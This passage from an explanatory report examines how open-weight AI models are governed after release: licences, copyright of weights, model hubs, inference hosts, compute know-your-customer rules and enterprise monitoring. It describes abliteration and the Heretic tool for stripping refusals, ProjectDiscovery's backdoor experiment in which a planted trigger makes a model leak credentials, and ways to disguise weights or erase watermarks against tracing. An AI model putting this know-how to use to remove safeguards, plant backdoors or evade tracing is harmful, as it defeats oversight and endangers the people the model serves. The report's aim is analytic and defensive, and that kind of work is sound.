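But Moonshot's control over hosts doesn't by itself prevent misuse. A host could pay Moonshot its full share and run K3 without filters, unless their private agreement required them. The agreement also makes it easier to apply US trade rules to the host, since the host is then doing business with a Chinese company, not just downloading a model.

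Moonshot gains no comparable control over private users. The licence exempts internal use from the special conditions, and someone who runs K3 on their own computers has no reason to contact the company. Few people can do this, because K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in files of 1.56 terabytes, and analysts told Reuters that few customers would run it themselves. Most use will therefore probably go through hosts, which makes the licence more effective than the same terms would be for a model that fits on a laptop. The licence is least effective against a well-funded group that can run K3 itself and wants to keep its work secret.

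### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

A use policy is meant to apply to a model's derivatives as well. When someone fine-tunes a model, the new weights retain most of its capabilities, but the licence terms stay visible only if that person copies them onto the new model's page. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens.

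The researchers collected the records of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified just over a million links between a model and its derivative. They then used a program to search the models' licences for restrictions on harmful uses such as surveillance or malware. They tested the program on 200 licences that a person and a language model had classified. The program found 91% of those with such restrictions, and 96% of the licences it flagged had them.

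The researchers started from 1,916 restricted models with no recorded parent and followed their 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps, counting each fine-tuning, merge, compression or similar change as a step. The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, roughly 59% would still show a restriction after one step and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also looked at whether the public record was good enough to determine which restrictions applied to a model. They counted the record as inadequate if licence information was missing for the model or an ancestor, or if a merge had combined conflicting terms that nobody had clearly reconciled. Only 38% of direct derivatives had an adequate record. The share was sometimes above half between the second and fourth steps of derivation, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They define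 the governance horizon as the first step at which this share is 20% or less, which is the seventh.

That number makes the situation sound better than it is, because most derivatives already lack an adequate record at the first step. If the cutoff were 40% instead of 20%, the horizon would be one step. The horizon describes only public evidence, so a restriction may still legally bind a distant descendant, and a developer might prove the connection in another way, for example with a fingerprint in the weights. The study also covers only one hub at one moment, so it can't show whether the problem is growing.

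Part of the loss comes from people replacing restrictive terms with permissive ones. *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, an audit of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects, found that this removed restrictive clauses in 35.5% of cases where a model became part of an application. Someone who merges two restricted models may also have to follow two different lists of forbidden uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found that licences differ in which uses they forbid and how they word those restrictions.

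Even a large company can make the terms hard to follow. On its *Kimi-K3* (2026) page, NVIDIA lists its own model agreement and a "Modified MIT License", a name Moonshot no longer uses for its terms. NVIDIA may have a separate arrangement with Moonshot, but a developer who relied on the label would miss the $20 million condition.

If a company doesn't disclose which model it used to build a product, outsiders may not know which licence to check. Fortune (2026) reports that the programming company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 model. In *Output derivatives clause*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, a participant complained that Cursor had not disclosed this. That doesn't establish that Cursor breached Kimi's licence.

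Xu and colleagues argue that records of a model's origin should pass automatically to its derivatives. Their comparison with PyPI, a library of Python software whose packages list their dependencies in a form that computers can read, gives some support. Licences there became less strict over the first two steps but then levelled off. The comparison is loose because it measures how strict the licences are, while the horizon measures whether anyone can determine the terms.

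The researchers also simulated two rules that a hub could adopt. If derivatives inherited their ancestors' terms, the horizon barely moved when the hub enforced the rule for half the models with missing information, because many had no ancestor with known terms. Requiring every model to declare a licence raised the average horizon to 8.5 steps at half enforcement and almost 20 at three-quarters. But this second rule treated a model as restricted when there was nothing to inherit, so part of the improvement came from assigning restrictions that no developer had chosen.

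### Whether copyright protects the weights

A developer that finds a breach and knows who committed it may still have a weak legal case. An ordinary software licence permits what copyright would otherwise forbid, such as copying and distributing the work. A user who breaks the conditions can lose that permission and infringe the copyright. But if copyright doesn't cover the weights, the user never needed the permission and loses little when the developer withdraws it.

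*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that weights are largely not copyrightable because they may be purely functional. They amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright does not protect procedures. *From Software to Models* (Beldiman, 2026) also seriously doubts that copyright covers trained models, and therefore that conventional open-source licences for them are valid. *Licensing Machine Learning models*, in The Turing Way handbook for researchers, says courts or legislatures will have to settle the matter. Meanwhile, many organisations take the risk of acting as if weights were protected.

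Contract law might fill some of the gap, because people can promise not to do things that the law would otherwise allow. The developer first has to show that the user made such a promise, and has a much stronger claim against someone who clicked "accept" before a gated download than against someone who got a copy from a friend and never saw the terms. In the US, federal copyright law can also override state contract claims that would create rights too similar to copyright, a doctrine called preemption. Henderson and Lemley think recent decisions on preemption may weaken developers' claims, though courts in different parts of the country disagree. They expect bans on competing models to be even harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses, and think laws against hacking or bypassing technical locks offer developers limited help.

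A signed agreement avoids much of this uncertainty. If a host promises Moonshot a share of its revenue and doesn't pay, Moonshot can rely on that promise without first proving that it owns the weights. But if a host refuses to sign and sells K3 anyway, Moonshot has to rely on its public licence. The licence grants permission on certain conditions, but it has no clause by which users accept the terms and none that specifies which country's law applies. The requirement to sign probably works best on large companies that want a dependable relationship with Moonshot and would rather pay than test the law.

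### What OpenMDW is for

The same uncertainty worries people who want to use models legitimately. A company may download weights under a software licence and still not know whether it has all the rights it needs. To address this, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, released version 1.1 of its OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) licence on 28 May 2026.

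OpenMDW covers everything in a model's release, including the weights, data, documentation and software. It gives recipients permission under any copyright, patent, database or trade secret rights that apply, so they don't have to work out which right protects which file. Anyone who distributes the material must keep the licence and notices with it. The licence does not restrict the model's outputs.

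The main penalty in the OpenMDW licence is meant to protect the model's providers from lawsuits. A user who sues anyone claiming that the model's materials infringe a patent or copyright loses all rights under the licence, unless the suit responds to one against that user. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that the copyright provision might prove controversial, because some programmers believe that AI developers misused their code as training data. He saw no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to a standard licence such as Apache 2.0. Dolan reports that Nvidia has nevertheless adopted OpenMDW for 19 models.

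OpenMDW therefore makes a developer's permission clearer but adds no control over misuse. A developer that wants to forbid harmful uses still needs other terms and has to persuade a court to enforce them.

### The record of enforcement

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that no model developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. Developers had suspended some accounts, but only on their own platforms. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes one known case in which a hub acted under an upstream licence. Hugging Face removed a fine-tuned model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing, citing the licence of a project the model was built on.

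Restrictions may still have an effect despite the lack of lawsuits. A company with a legal department may avoid a model because its licence is unfamiliar or hard to interpret, a risk Fontana warns businesses about. But the people most worried about breaking a licence are unlikely to be planning serious crimes. Suing is also risky for the developer, because a ruling that its terms are unenforceable would weaken its threat to sue other users.

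Policymakers have sometimes treated these terms as a more dependable safeguard. In 2024, when a US government agency asked whether open models could harm fairness in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, Meta cited the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibited. California's AI Transparency Act requires models to come with certain terms of responsible use. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses directly. They argue that private restrictions can discourage honest research and limit competition, and that developers should not gain copyright-like control over something they may not own. A direct ban would avoid the dispute over who owns the weights, but somebody would still have to discover the misuse and identify the user.

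## Model hubs as gatekeepers

A developer can't realistically enforce a licence against thousands of private users, but most of those users get the model from the same few websites. The largest hub is Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million models, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Alibaba's ModelScope is a Chinese equivalent. A hub doesn't need a court's permission to refuse to host a model, so it keeps some control over published weights that the developer has lost, though only on its own site.

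### What a hub can do

On Hugging Face, an uploader can require people to log in, share contact details and accept terms before they download a model. These requirements apply only to the uploader's own page. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) points out that third-party copies may not require a login even when the original does, so people can get the same model without being tracked.

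Hubs also scan files for malicious code. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, explains that the security company Protect AI checks models and that users can see the results before downloading. The scan protects the person who downloads the model but doesn't check whether the model could be used to harm others, so a model that will explain how to build a bomb can pass if its files contain no malicious code.

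A model's page can name the model it was made from, but the uploader supplies that information and often leaves it out.

The strongest action a hub can take is to remove a model. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), the company may remove content at its sole discretion and close an account with or without cause. It can also "unrank" content, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Unranking presumably makes a model harder to find but leaves it available. When an account closes, Hugging Face tries to delete the user's repositories (the folders that hold a model's files) within 90 days, but it doesn't delete copies that other users have made.

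A hub has to know what its models do to use these powers well, and it depends heavily on uploaders' descriptions and users' reports for that information. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. Other users can add evidence there, but the uploader and anyone else who wants a copy can also see that the model may soon be removed.

### Rules on models without safeguards

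Hugging Face's policy mostly restricts models by their purpose. It bans sexual content that involves minors or was made without the subject's consent. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a ban on content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". This clearly covers a model built to write viruses. It is less clear whether it covers a general assistant that no longer refuses to write them, because most good programming models could write viruses if they stopped refusing.

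The Hugging Face rule that best fits models with missing safeguards requires users to take appropriate steps before uploading to minimise the risk that their content could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which archives the version in force in August 2026, quotes this rule and labels it as one for Australian users. Someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals has probably increased that risk. Hugging Face can also moderate content that fits none of its listed categories.

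Hugging Face hosts thousands of models advertised in their names as having no safeguards, so it evidently doesn't treat removing safeguards as a violation in itself. Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government regulates access to such models on ModelScope.

| Source | What it counted on Hugging Face | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Repositories with words such as "uncensored" in their names, tags or descriptions | Up to 9 September 2025 | 8,608 |
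| 10a Labs | Repositories of models that someone had deliberately stripped of safeguards | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed or converted copies of such models | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 8,164 |
| Michigan Public | Models altered by abliteration | May 2026 | Over 6,000 |

Abliteration finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a model's refusals and edits the model's weights to suppress that pattern. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed only about 600 abliterated models in 2024.

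None of these figures is a count of distinct models. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which could catch harmless models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used GPT-5 to sort the repositories, and nobody checked GPT-5's accuracy against human judgements. But the labels seem to reflect how the models behave. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on 50 unsafe requests, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

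Use is harder to estimate. Sokhansanj found that the 8,608 repositories had 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models without safeguards make up a small share of downloads, though the number is still large.

Abliterated models have also become much easier to make. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original abliterated models a month before the release of Heretic, a program that automates abliteration, and about 338 a month afterwards. Michigan Public reports that Heretic needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. If a hub deleted every abliterated model but kept the models they were made from, users could quickly make new ones. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, is already working to keep his tool available in case hubs take such models down. He objects to a few companies deciding what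 is acceptable, and people have legitimate uses for models without safeguards, such as security research.

### A takedown in numbers

Suppose Hugging Face removed gpt-oss-120b three days after its release because someone had discovered a serious danger in it. Casper and colleagues report 3 million downloads of the model a month, or about 100,000 a day. At that rate, people would have downloaded it about 300,000 times before the removal, or about 4,000 times if Hugging Face had removed it after only an hour. The monthly figure comes from well after the launch, so the real number in the first three days could be higher or lower.

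Far fewer than 300,000 people would hold a copy after 300,000 downloads. As Sokhansanj explains, a user who starts a new cloud machine may download the same model again, and Hugging Face publishes no count of distinct users. But if only one download in a hundred left somebody with a lasting copy, there would still be 3,000 holders. If one in a thousand of them uploaded the model again, three new copies would appear. Hugging Face could remove any copies on its own site, but not those on a private server or another hub.

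Hugging Face could remove the model if OpenAI asked, but OpenAI would have little legal basis to demand removal, because the model's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone share copies.

Derivatives would remain as well. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release. 10a Labs found that other users make an average of 2.4 repackaged copies of each model without safeguards, mostly in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. Some copies are on Ollama, a separate registry from which users can install a model with one command. Of the 1,643 applications 10a Labs found that use or recommend models without safeguards, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

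A hub may best limit the distribution of models by acting against the accounts that repackage them. More than a thousand accounts made the original models, but just three made 52% of the repackaged copies, so closing those three would remove about half the listed copies. One of them, Triangle104, has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed the account. It claims that the models are still available elsewhere, which is likely, but doesn't say how many.

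Closing accounts would also affect a lot of harmless work. Another of the three, RichardErkhov, has converted more than 26,000 models, and 10a Labs counted 364 of them as having no safeguards. Since much of this conversion is automated, a new account could probably redo the work.

### How LLaMA spread in 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March somebody posted a torrent link to the files on the forum 4chan. People who download a file by torrent also send pieces of it to one another, so no single site has to hold the whole file and none can remove it.

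Copies also appeared on Hugging Face. Meta asked Hugging Face to remove them on 6 March, and it complied. On 20 March Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing code, about a program that downloaded the weights from another source. GitHub took the program down the next day. The torrent kept working, and in July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

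The sites that received the notices removed the files, although no court had decided whether copyright covers model weights. A site has good reason to remove files before anyone tests the claim, because US law protects it from copyright liability if it responds promptly to notices. Copyright can therefore give a developer influence over a hub even if the developer's claim against a user would fail. But each notice removed only one source of the files, and people continued to share them elsewhere.

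### How Civitai's banned models moved to Hugging Face

Civitai, a marketplace for image-generating models, had more control over its site than Meta had over LLaMA. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it banned models designed to recreate real people. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of them. Most of the models depicted women, and users had made nonconsensual pornography with them.

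Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed models of real people, and users had begun to organise before that period started. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, they downloaded the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, some with a tool that transferred them in batches. They gave the new pages names like "Test model", so visitors couldn't tell what the models did and searches for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. A separate website listed which page held which model.

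Hugging Face didn't respond to 404 Media. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, its reporters sent the company a list of model addresses in July 2025. Hugging Face removed only some of the models and did not ban the most active uploaders, who had many similar models on the site.

The ban probably made the models harder for casual users to find. 404 Media found only about a tenth of the deleted models in its count, though people may have posted others elsewhere. Payment companies had forced Civitai to change, but they had no comparable power over the people who saved the files. Many of these models were LoRAs, which are much quicker to copy than large language models.

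### Tracing a derivative to its parent

The archive website could find the re-uploaded models by their hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and identical files have the same hash. Hugging Face could use the same method to block known files if it had Civitai's list. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this method finds only exact copies.

A digital signature adds proof of who published a file. The developer signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed exactly this file, but not that the model is safe. If someone alters the model, the signature no longer matches, but they can publish the altered version without one.

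Investigators can trace an altered model to its parent by comparing their weights. Separately trained models usually start from different random numbers, so their weights don't match even if the models have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than chance would explain. Compression preserves most of this resemblance, while merging or long further training weakens it. Someone can also disguise a model by reordering its internal units together with their connections, which moves the weights without changing the model's answers, so a good comparison has to allow for reordering.

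A close match proves that two models are related, but it doesn't show which came first or whether both descend from a third. Upload dates help establish the order, although a developer may have kept the older model private. The comparison also requires both sets of weights, so it can't identify a model that a company offers only as a service. It also fails if someone trains a new model on the old one's answers, because the new model has its own weights.

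A developer can prepare for these cases by embedding a mark in the model before release. It might train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a service it suspects of using the model. Getting that answer is strong evidence if it is very unlikely by chance and the developer can prove that it chose the phrase beforehand. Other marks are numerical patterns in the weights, which investigators can check only if they have the files. Further training may erase either kind of mark, and a person who discovers the secret phrase can train the model to ignore it.

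Marks could be more useful in a gated release. If Meta had given every approved researcher a slightly different copy of LLaMA, it might have learned whose copy reached 4chan, unless the recipients had compared copies and removed the differences. In an open download everyone gets the same file, so a mark can identify the model but not the person who misused it.

Casper and colleagues list tracing among the open technical problems for open-weight models. Tracing also has to work over several generations of modification. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models that people have altered at least twice.

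### Hugging Face's incentives and Nvidia's purchase

A hub is useful because it has nearly everything, which gives the company running it a reason to host widely and remove little. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face said it preferred to help users and uploaders settle conflicts themselves and would intervene "only when necessary". This approach suits a disagreement over a badly documented model but works poorly when the person harmed has never heard of the site.

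Hugging Face also runs some models on its own computers, in hosted apps called Spaces, where it could require filters. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found evidence of output moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited, although Hugging Face's policy prohibits nonconsensual intimate imagery. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that seven of the nine top image-editing Spaces undressed a woman in an AI-generated picture when the researchers prompted them to. The difficulty of recalling downloaded files therefore can't fully explain Hugging Face's weak moderation.

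Hugging Face's decisions can also be inconsistent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company kept similar models of Joe Biden. China was blocking Hugging Face at the time. A hub that has broad discretion and applies its rules unevenly invites the suspicion that it is trying to please a government, though the removal doesn't prove that Hugging Face was.

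On 3 September 2026 the chip company Nvidia confirmed it would buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the hub would continue to support models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

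Huang's promises address competition more than safety. Nvidia earns money when people run models, so it has a reason to keep the hub full of them. It also publishes its own models, and could remove or demote its competitors' models. But Nvidia has more to lose from a scandal than Hugging Face does now, and could easily afford more moderators. How it will balance these interests is uncertain, but one company would have a stake in the models, the hub and the chips.

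### What the law requires of hubs

Hubs' legal duties mostly concern particular kinds of illegal content. In the US, a copyright owner can send a takedown notice, and the uploader can dispute it. Hugging Face's policy then gives the owner 14 business days to take legal action. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to let people report illegal content and to give reasons for removals, but does not require them to monitor everything users upload.

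These rules don't help much with a general text model that no longer refuses harmful requests, because sharing one is usually legal. Australia's online safety standards, in force since December 2024, go further by including a category for platforms that distribute AI models. That category probably explains Hugging Face's rule about reducing risks before upload. China's national standards body, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities work together on clearer rules about prohibited uses and security duties, as Tse and colleagues note, but the recommendation is not legally binding.

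The law on sexual deepfakes has been moving from the images to the tools that make them. In July 2025, Transformer reported that sharing such images without consent was illegal in the US and the UK, but neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools. A year later, according to Engadget, the EU and the UK were taking steps to ban apps that "nudify" people. Such a ban fits a Space that makes a person in a photograph appear nude, but it is less clear whether it would cover model weights that can do the same once somebody else runs them.

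## Companies that run open-weight models: inference hosts, renters of computing power and in-house users

A hub that distributes a model's files learns little about what happens to them afterwards. Running the model requires processors, and whoever operates them can exercise some of the control that the developer gave up. An inference host, which runs the model for paying customers, can exercise the most. A company that only rents out processors can exercise much less, and an organisation that runs a model for itself controls only its own use. Nobody else controls what a private user with suitable hardware does with a model, although the ordinary law still applies.

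### Inference hosts

On a host such as Together AI, Fireworks or one of the large clouds, every request comes from an account and passes through the host's computers. The host can therefore use accounts, filters and logs as a developer does when it serves its own model, and can replace or withdraw the model for all its customers at once. Tse and colleagues write that after release, identity checks and monitoring move from the developer to the platforms that distribute a model and the organisations that deploy it.

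Some developers depend on these hosts. Webster and Xu point out that Moonshot had so little computing capacity that it paused new sign-ups after launching Kimi K3, and that it almost certainly needs other providers to meet demand. A developer in that position can't easily turn away hosts that monitor their customers poorly.

Hosts give themselves broad powers in their terms. Together AI forbids illegal use and harmful content, according to ConductAtlas' copy of its terms, and ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy Restrictions* lists weapons development and malware among the banned purposes. Together AI may suspend a customer at any time, with or without cause or notice, and accepts no liability for doing so, according to a clause ConductAtlas quotes. AWS, which sells both open-weight and closed models on Bedrock, may first ask the customer for an explanation. Databricks' ban on using Kimi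 models to build a competitor protects a business interest and has little to do with safety.

A clause that lets a host suspend any user doesn't require the host to look for misuse, and little else does, at least in the United States. A developer that releases a model under the MIT or Apache 2.0 license can't require hosts to install filters or report what they see, though Moonshot could ask for both in its private agreements with K3's hosts. US law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but not to search for it. For most other kinds of misuse, the host decides how hard to look and whom to tell.

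Many organisations apparently do little to monitor for misuse. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected practitioners' views for the US standards agency NIST in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). One participant said that people can fine-tune models to produce child sexual abuse material and that a lot of organisations don't monitor for it. Others said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that customers have to want monitoring before anyone will pay for it. The report draws on notes from three workshops in 2025 and on 87 papers, so it is good evidence of practitioners' concerns, but it can't be used to estimate what share of hosts fail to monitor.

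The same report cites an earlier study of transparency, which found that developers learn how people use their models only if a deployer monitors the use, or hears about it from a customer, and passes the information on. For a closed model on Bedrock, Anthropic and AWS have a contract that can specify who passes on what, but a host that has downloaded GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence may never have been in contact with Z.ai.

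Competition between hosts further limits the effect of each host's decisions. Each has the developer's old powers over its own service, but none controls the model as a whole. If one of the seven providers that offered K3 on its first day bans a customer for trying to write malware, the customer can open an account with another that afternoon and get the same model. If six withdrew K3 because of a newly discovered danger, the seventh could keep selling it and would probably gain their customers.

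### Companies that rent out processors

Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, lists computing providers separately from hosting services in its chart of who does what with open models. One company can be both. AWS runs Llama and can check the traffic when a customer uses the model through its Bedrock service, but it runs only the machines when the customer rents processors and loads Llama onto them.

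In the second case the provider knows who pays, how many processors the customer uses and for how long, and how much data goes in and out. It doesn't normally see the requests or even which model is running. Because the provider owns the hardware, it could often look inside a rented machine, but customers pay for the assurance that it won't. Some processors can also encrypt their memory so that the owner can't read it. The provider can still switch the machines off, so in STAMP's terms it has a powerful control action but very little feedback about when to use it.

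A company that rents out computing power will notice when a customer trains a frontier model, because training takes thousands of processors for weeks or months. Running a finished model takes far fewer, and the company may not be able to tell from the bill whether a customer is a hospital summarising patient notes or a gang writing fraudulent emails.

One response is to make providers find out who their customers are. Such know-your-customer rules come from banking, where a bank must establish a person's identity before opening an account. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed similar rules for companies that rent out processors, storage and networks. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to identify foreign customers, and the people who ultimately owned the accounts, by details such as name, address, means of payment, email and IP address. They would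 also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department could have restricted or banned accounts for particular people or countries.

The proposal rested on a January 2021 executive order, which called for the identity checks, and an October 2023 order, which added the reports on AI training. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. That revocation left the 2021 order in place, so the department could still finalize the identity-check requirement, which is not binding until then.

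Even a finished rule would have suited open-weight models poorly. The reports concerned training, so they wouldn't have covered a customer who downloads a trained model and only runs it. The identity checks would have covered that customer only if they were foreign, and would have given the provider a name but no information about what the machines were doing. A verified name helps mostly after an attack, when the police have traced it to a rented machine and want to know who rented it.

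The name may also belong to somebody else. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of using export-restricted Nvidia chips through infrastructure in Thailand. This is an official's allegation in a trade dispute, and it concerns a developer, not a user of downloaded weights. But if it is correct, a check that stopped at the company operating the Thai machines would have missed Moonshot. The operators of the chikungunya platform similarly hid behind relay computers in the United States.

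Identity checks also have drawbacks. Small providers have to pay for them, honest customers lose some privacy, and foreign customers who object to them can rent from a provider in a country that doesn't require them. The case for checks is stronger for large jobs, where there are fewer customers to check and the risks are greater.

### Organisations that run a model for themselves

A company that runs a model itself can keep confidential data on its own machines, choose its own safeguards, and keep a version it likes for as long as it wants. Some companies also need a model for work that closed ones refuse, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed using Chinese open-weight models in their regular operations, and that these models cost 60 to 90% less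 than American ones. The three companies could get much of that saving from a host too, so the price alone doesn't show whose computers they use.

An organisation that runs the model itself has nobody upstream to filter its requests, notice an attack or withdraw a faulty version. Microsoft and Nvidia published a joint paper on this in October 2026, which Michael Scovetta of Microsoft announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (2026). Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises the paper's advice. In Scovetta's view, open and closed models share many risks, and how those risks materialise depends on the deployment.

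Microsoft and Nvidia sort the risks into five categories, which they divide into 30 more specific types:

- cybersecurity
- data protection
- content
- interaction between people and AI
- bias

Their guidance is for companies that want to use a model responsibly. It can help them avoid an accident or an attack, but no one has to follow it, and a company that wants to misuse a model can ignore it.

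### Why a company should check the file before testing the model

Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means finding out where a model's files came from before testing what the model does. Somebody may have altered or repackaged the model since its developer published it. The company should check the developer's cryptographic signature to confirm that it has the original files. If there is no signature, it should record the integrity of the files as an unresolved risk.

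Even thorough testing can miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Testers see only how the model responds to the inputs they choose, and whoever planted the backdoor can choose a trigger that nobody would use by accident. The altered model might answer every other input exactly as the original does. If the trigger is a sequence of four words, each from a list of 10,000, there are 10,000⁴, or ten million billion, possible sequences. A tester who tried a million of them at random would have a one in ten billion chance of finding the right one.

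Help Net Security reports that researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, using only a public dataset and one rented processor. When they ran the model through a coding tool, the backdoor's trigger caused it to disclose the project's credentials. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights, in a built-in memory that some newer models use to retrieve learned information.

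A signature check would have caught both alterations, however small, but not a backdoor that was already in the file when the developer signed it. Researchers at F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, complain that most developers of open-weight models don't disclose their training data and that users have no guarantee of how the models were trained. They also warn that scanning a repository doesn't make its files safe, partly because developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format whose files can run hidden code when someone opens them.

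Large platforms do some of this checking for their customers. According to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*, Microsoft checks the prominent models it lists for backdoors and tampering as well as malware. These scans are useful, but an ordinary malware scanner can't recognise a backdoor in the weights because it contains no malicious code. A company that can't rule out a backdoor can still limit the damage by restricting what the model can access. ProjectDiscovery's model could leak credentials only because the coding tool gave it access to them.

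A company still has to test a model's behaviour after it knows which model it has. Microsoft and Nvidia warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without making it worse at its tasks, so the staff who use it may not notice. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model has to do the testing that OpenAI does in its fine-tuning service, then sign the new file itself.

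Testing has become somewhat easier. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tests and training tools that it developed with Microsoft and other companies around the same list of risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the tools cover everything from finding a weakness to measuring whether a repair worked. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has built the same list into an index that also checks whether a model still answers legitimate requests. Nvidia profits when companies run their own models, so it has an interest in making doing so look manageable, but anyone can inspect and try the tools.

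### Monitoring a model in use

Companies can't test before deployment for everything that staff, customers and attackers will do. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend that companies follow news of altered model versions, vulnerabilities and methods of misuse, and keep safeguards that they can change quickly, such as filters, access limits and human review. Retraining a model and distributing the new weights can take much longer.

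Rao and colleagues divide the monitoring of deployed AI systems into six categories. The table below lists each category with an example of what a company running its own model might monitor.

| Category | What it asks | Example in a company |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of contracts it summarises correctly |
| Operation | Is the service consistent? | Delays and failures on the company's servers |
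| Human factors | Is it clear to its users, and are its outputs good? | Whether staff accept wrong answers without checking |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract credentials |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Uses that the model's licence forbids |
| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to people more widely? | Effects on applicants whom the company never hires |

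A company is well placed to monitor the first five, because it has the logs and employs or serves the people who use the system. It is much less likely to notice the sixth, because the people affected may never deal with the company directly. When it does notice a problem, it has no obvious place to report it. Participants in the NIST workshops didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and said it is often unclear what to do when monitoring detects something odd.

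Workshop participants also raised more everyday obstacles. Monitoring costs money and needs experts whom many organisations don't have. Logs may contain private data. Employees with an approved AI tool may still ask another service some questions from a personal account, where their employer can't see them. One participant asked how to monitor a model on an isolated secure network at all, which is a problem for the defence users who have the strongest reasons to run their own models.

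NIST's participants left open who should do the monitoring. A company that runs a model itself almost has to monitor its own copy, because nobody else can see it. One participant said that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Within the company, though, the model can be as easy to monitor as any other software. But ten thousand companies may each monitor their own copy without anyone combining what they learn.

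### Private users and the size of Kimi K3

Someone who runs a model at home decides which filters to install, whether to keep logs and what to ask. Partnership on AI (2024) warned that cheap hardware makes misuse at home inexpensive and hard to monitor. The police can seize the computer and prosecute its owner, but they first need a reason to suspect a crime. That reason usually has to come from outside the computer, such as a suspicious purchase or a victim's report, and by then the harm may have happened.

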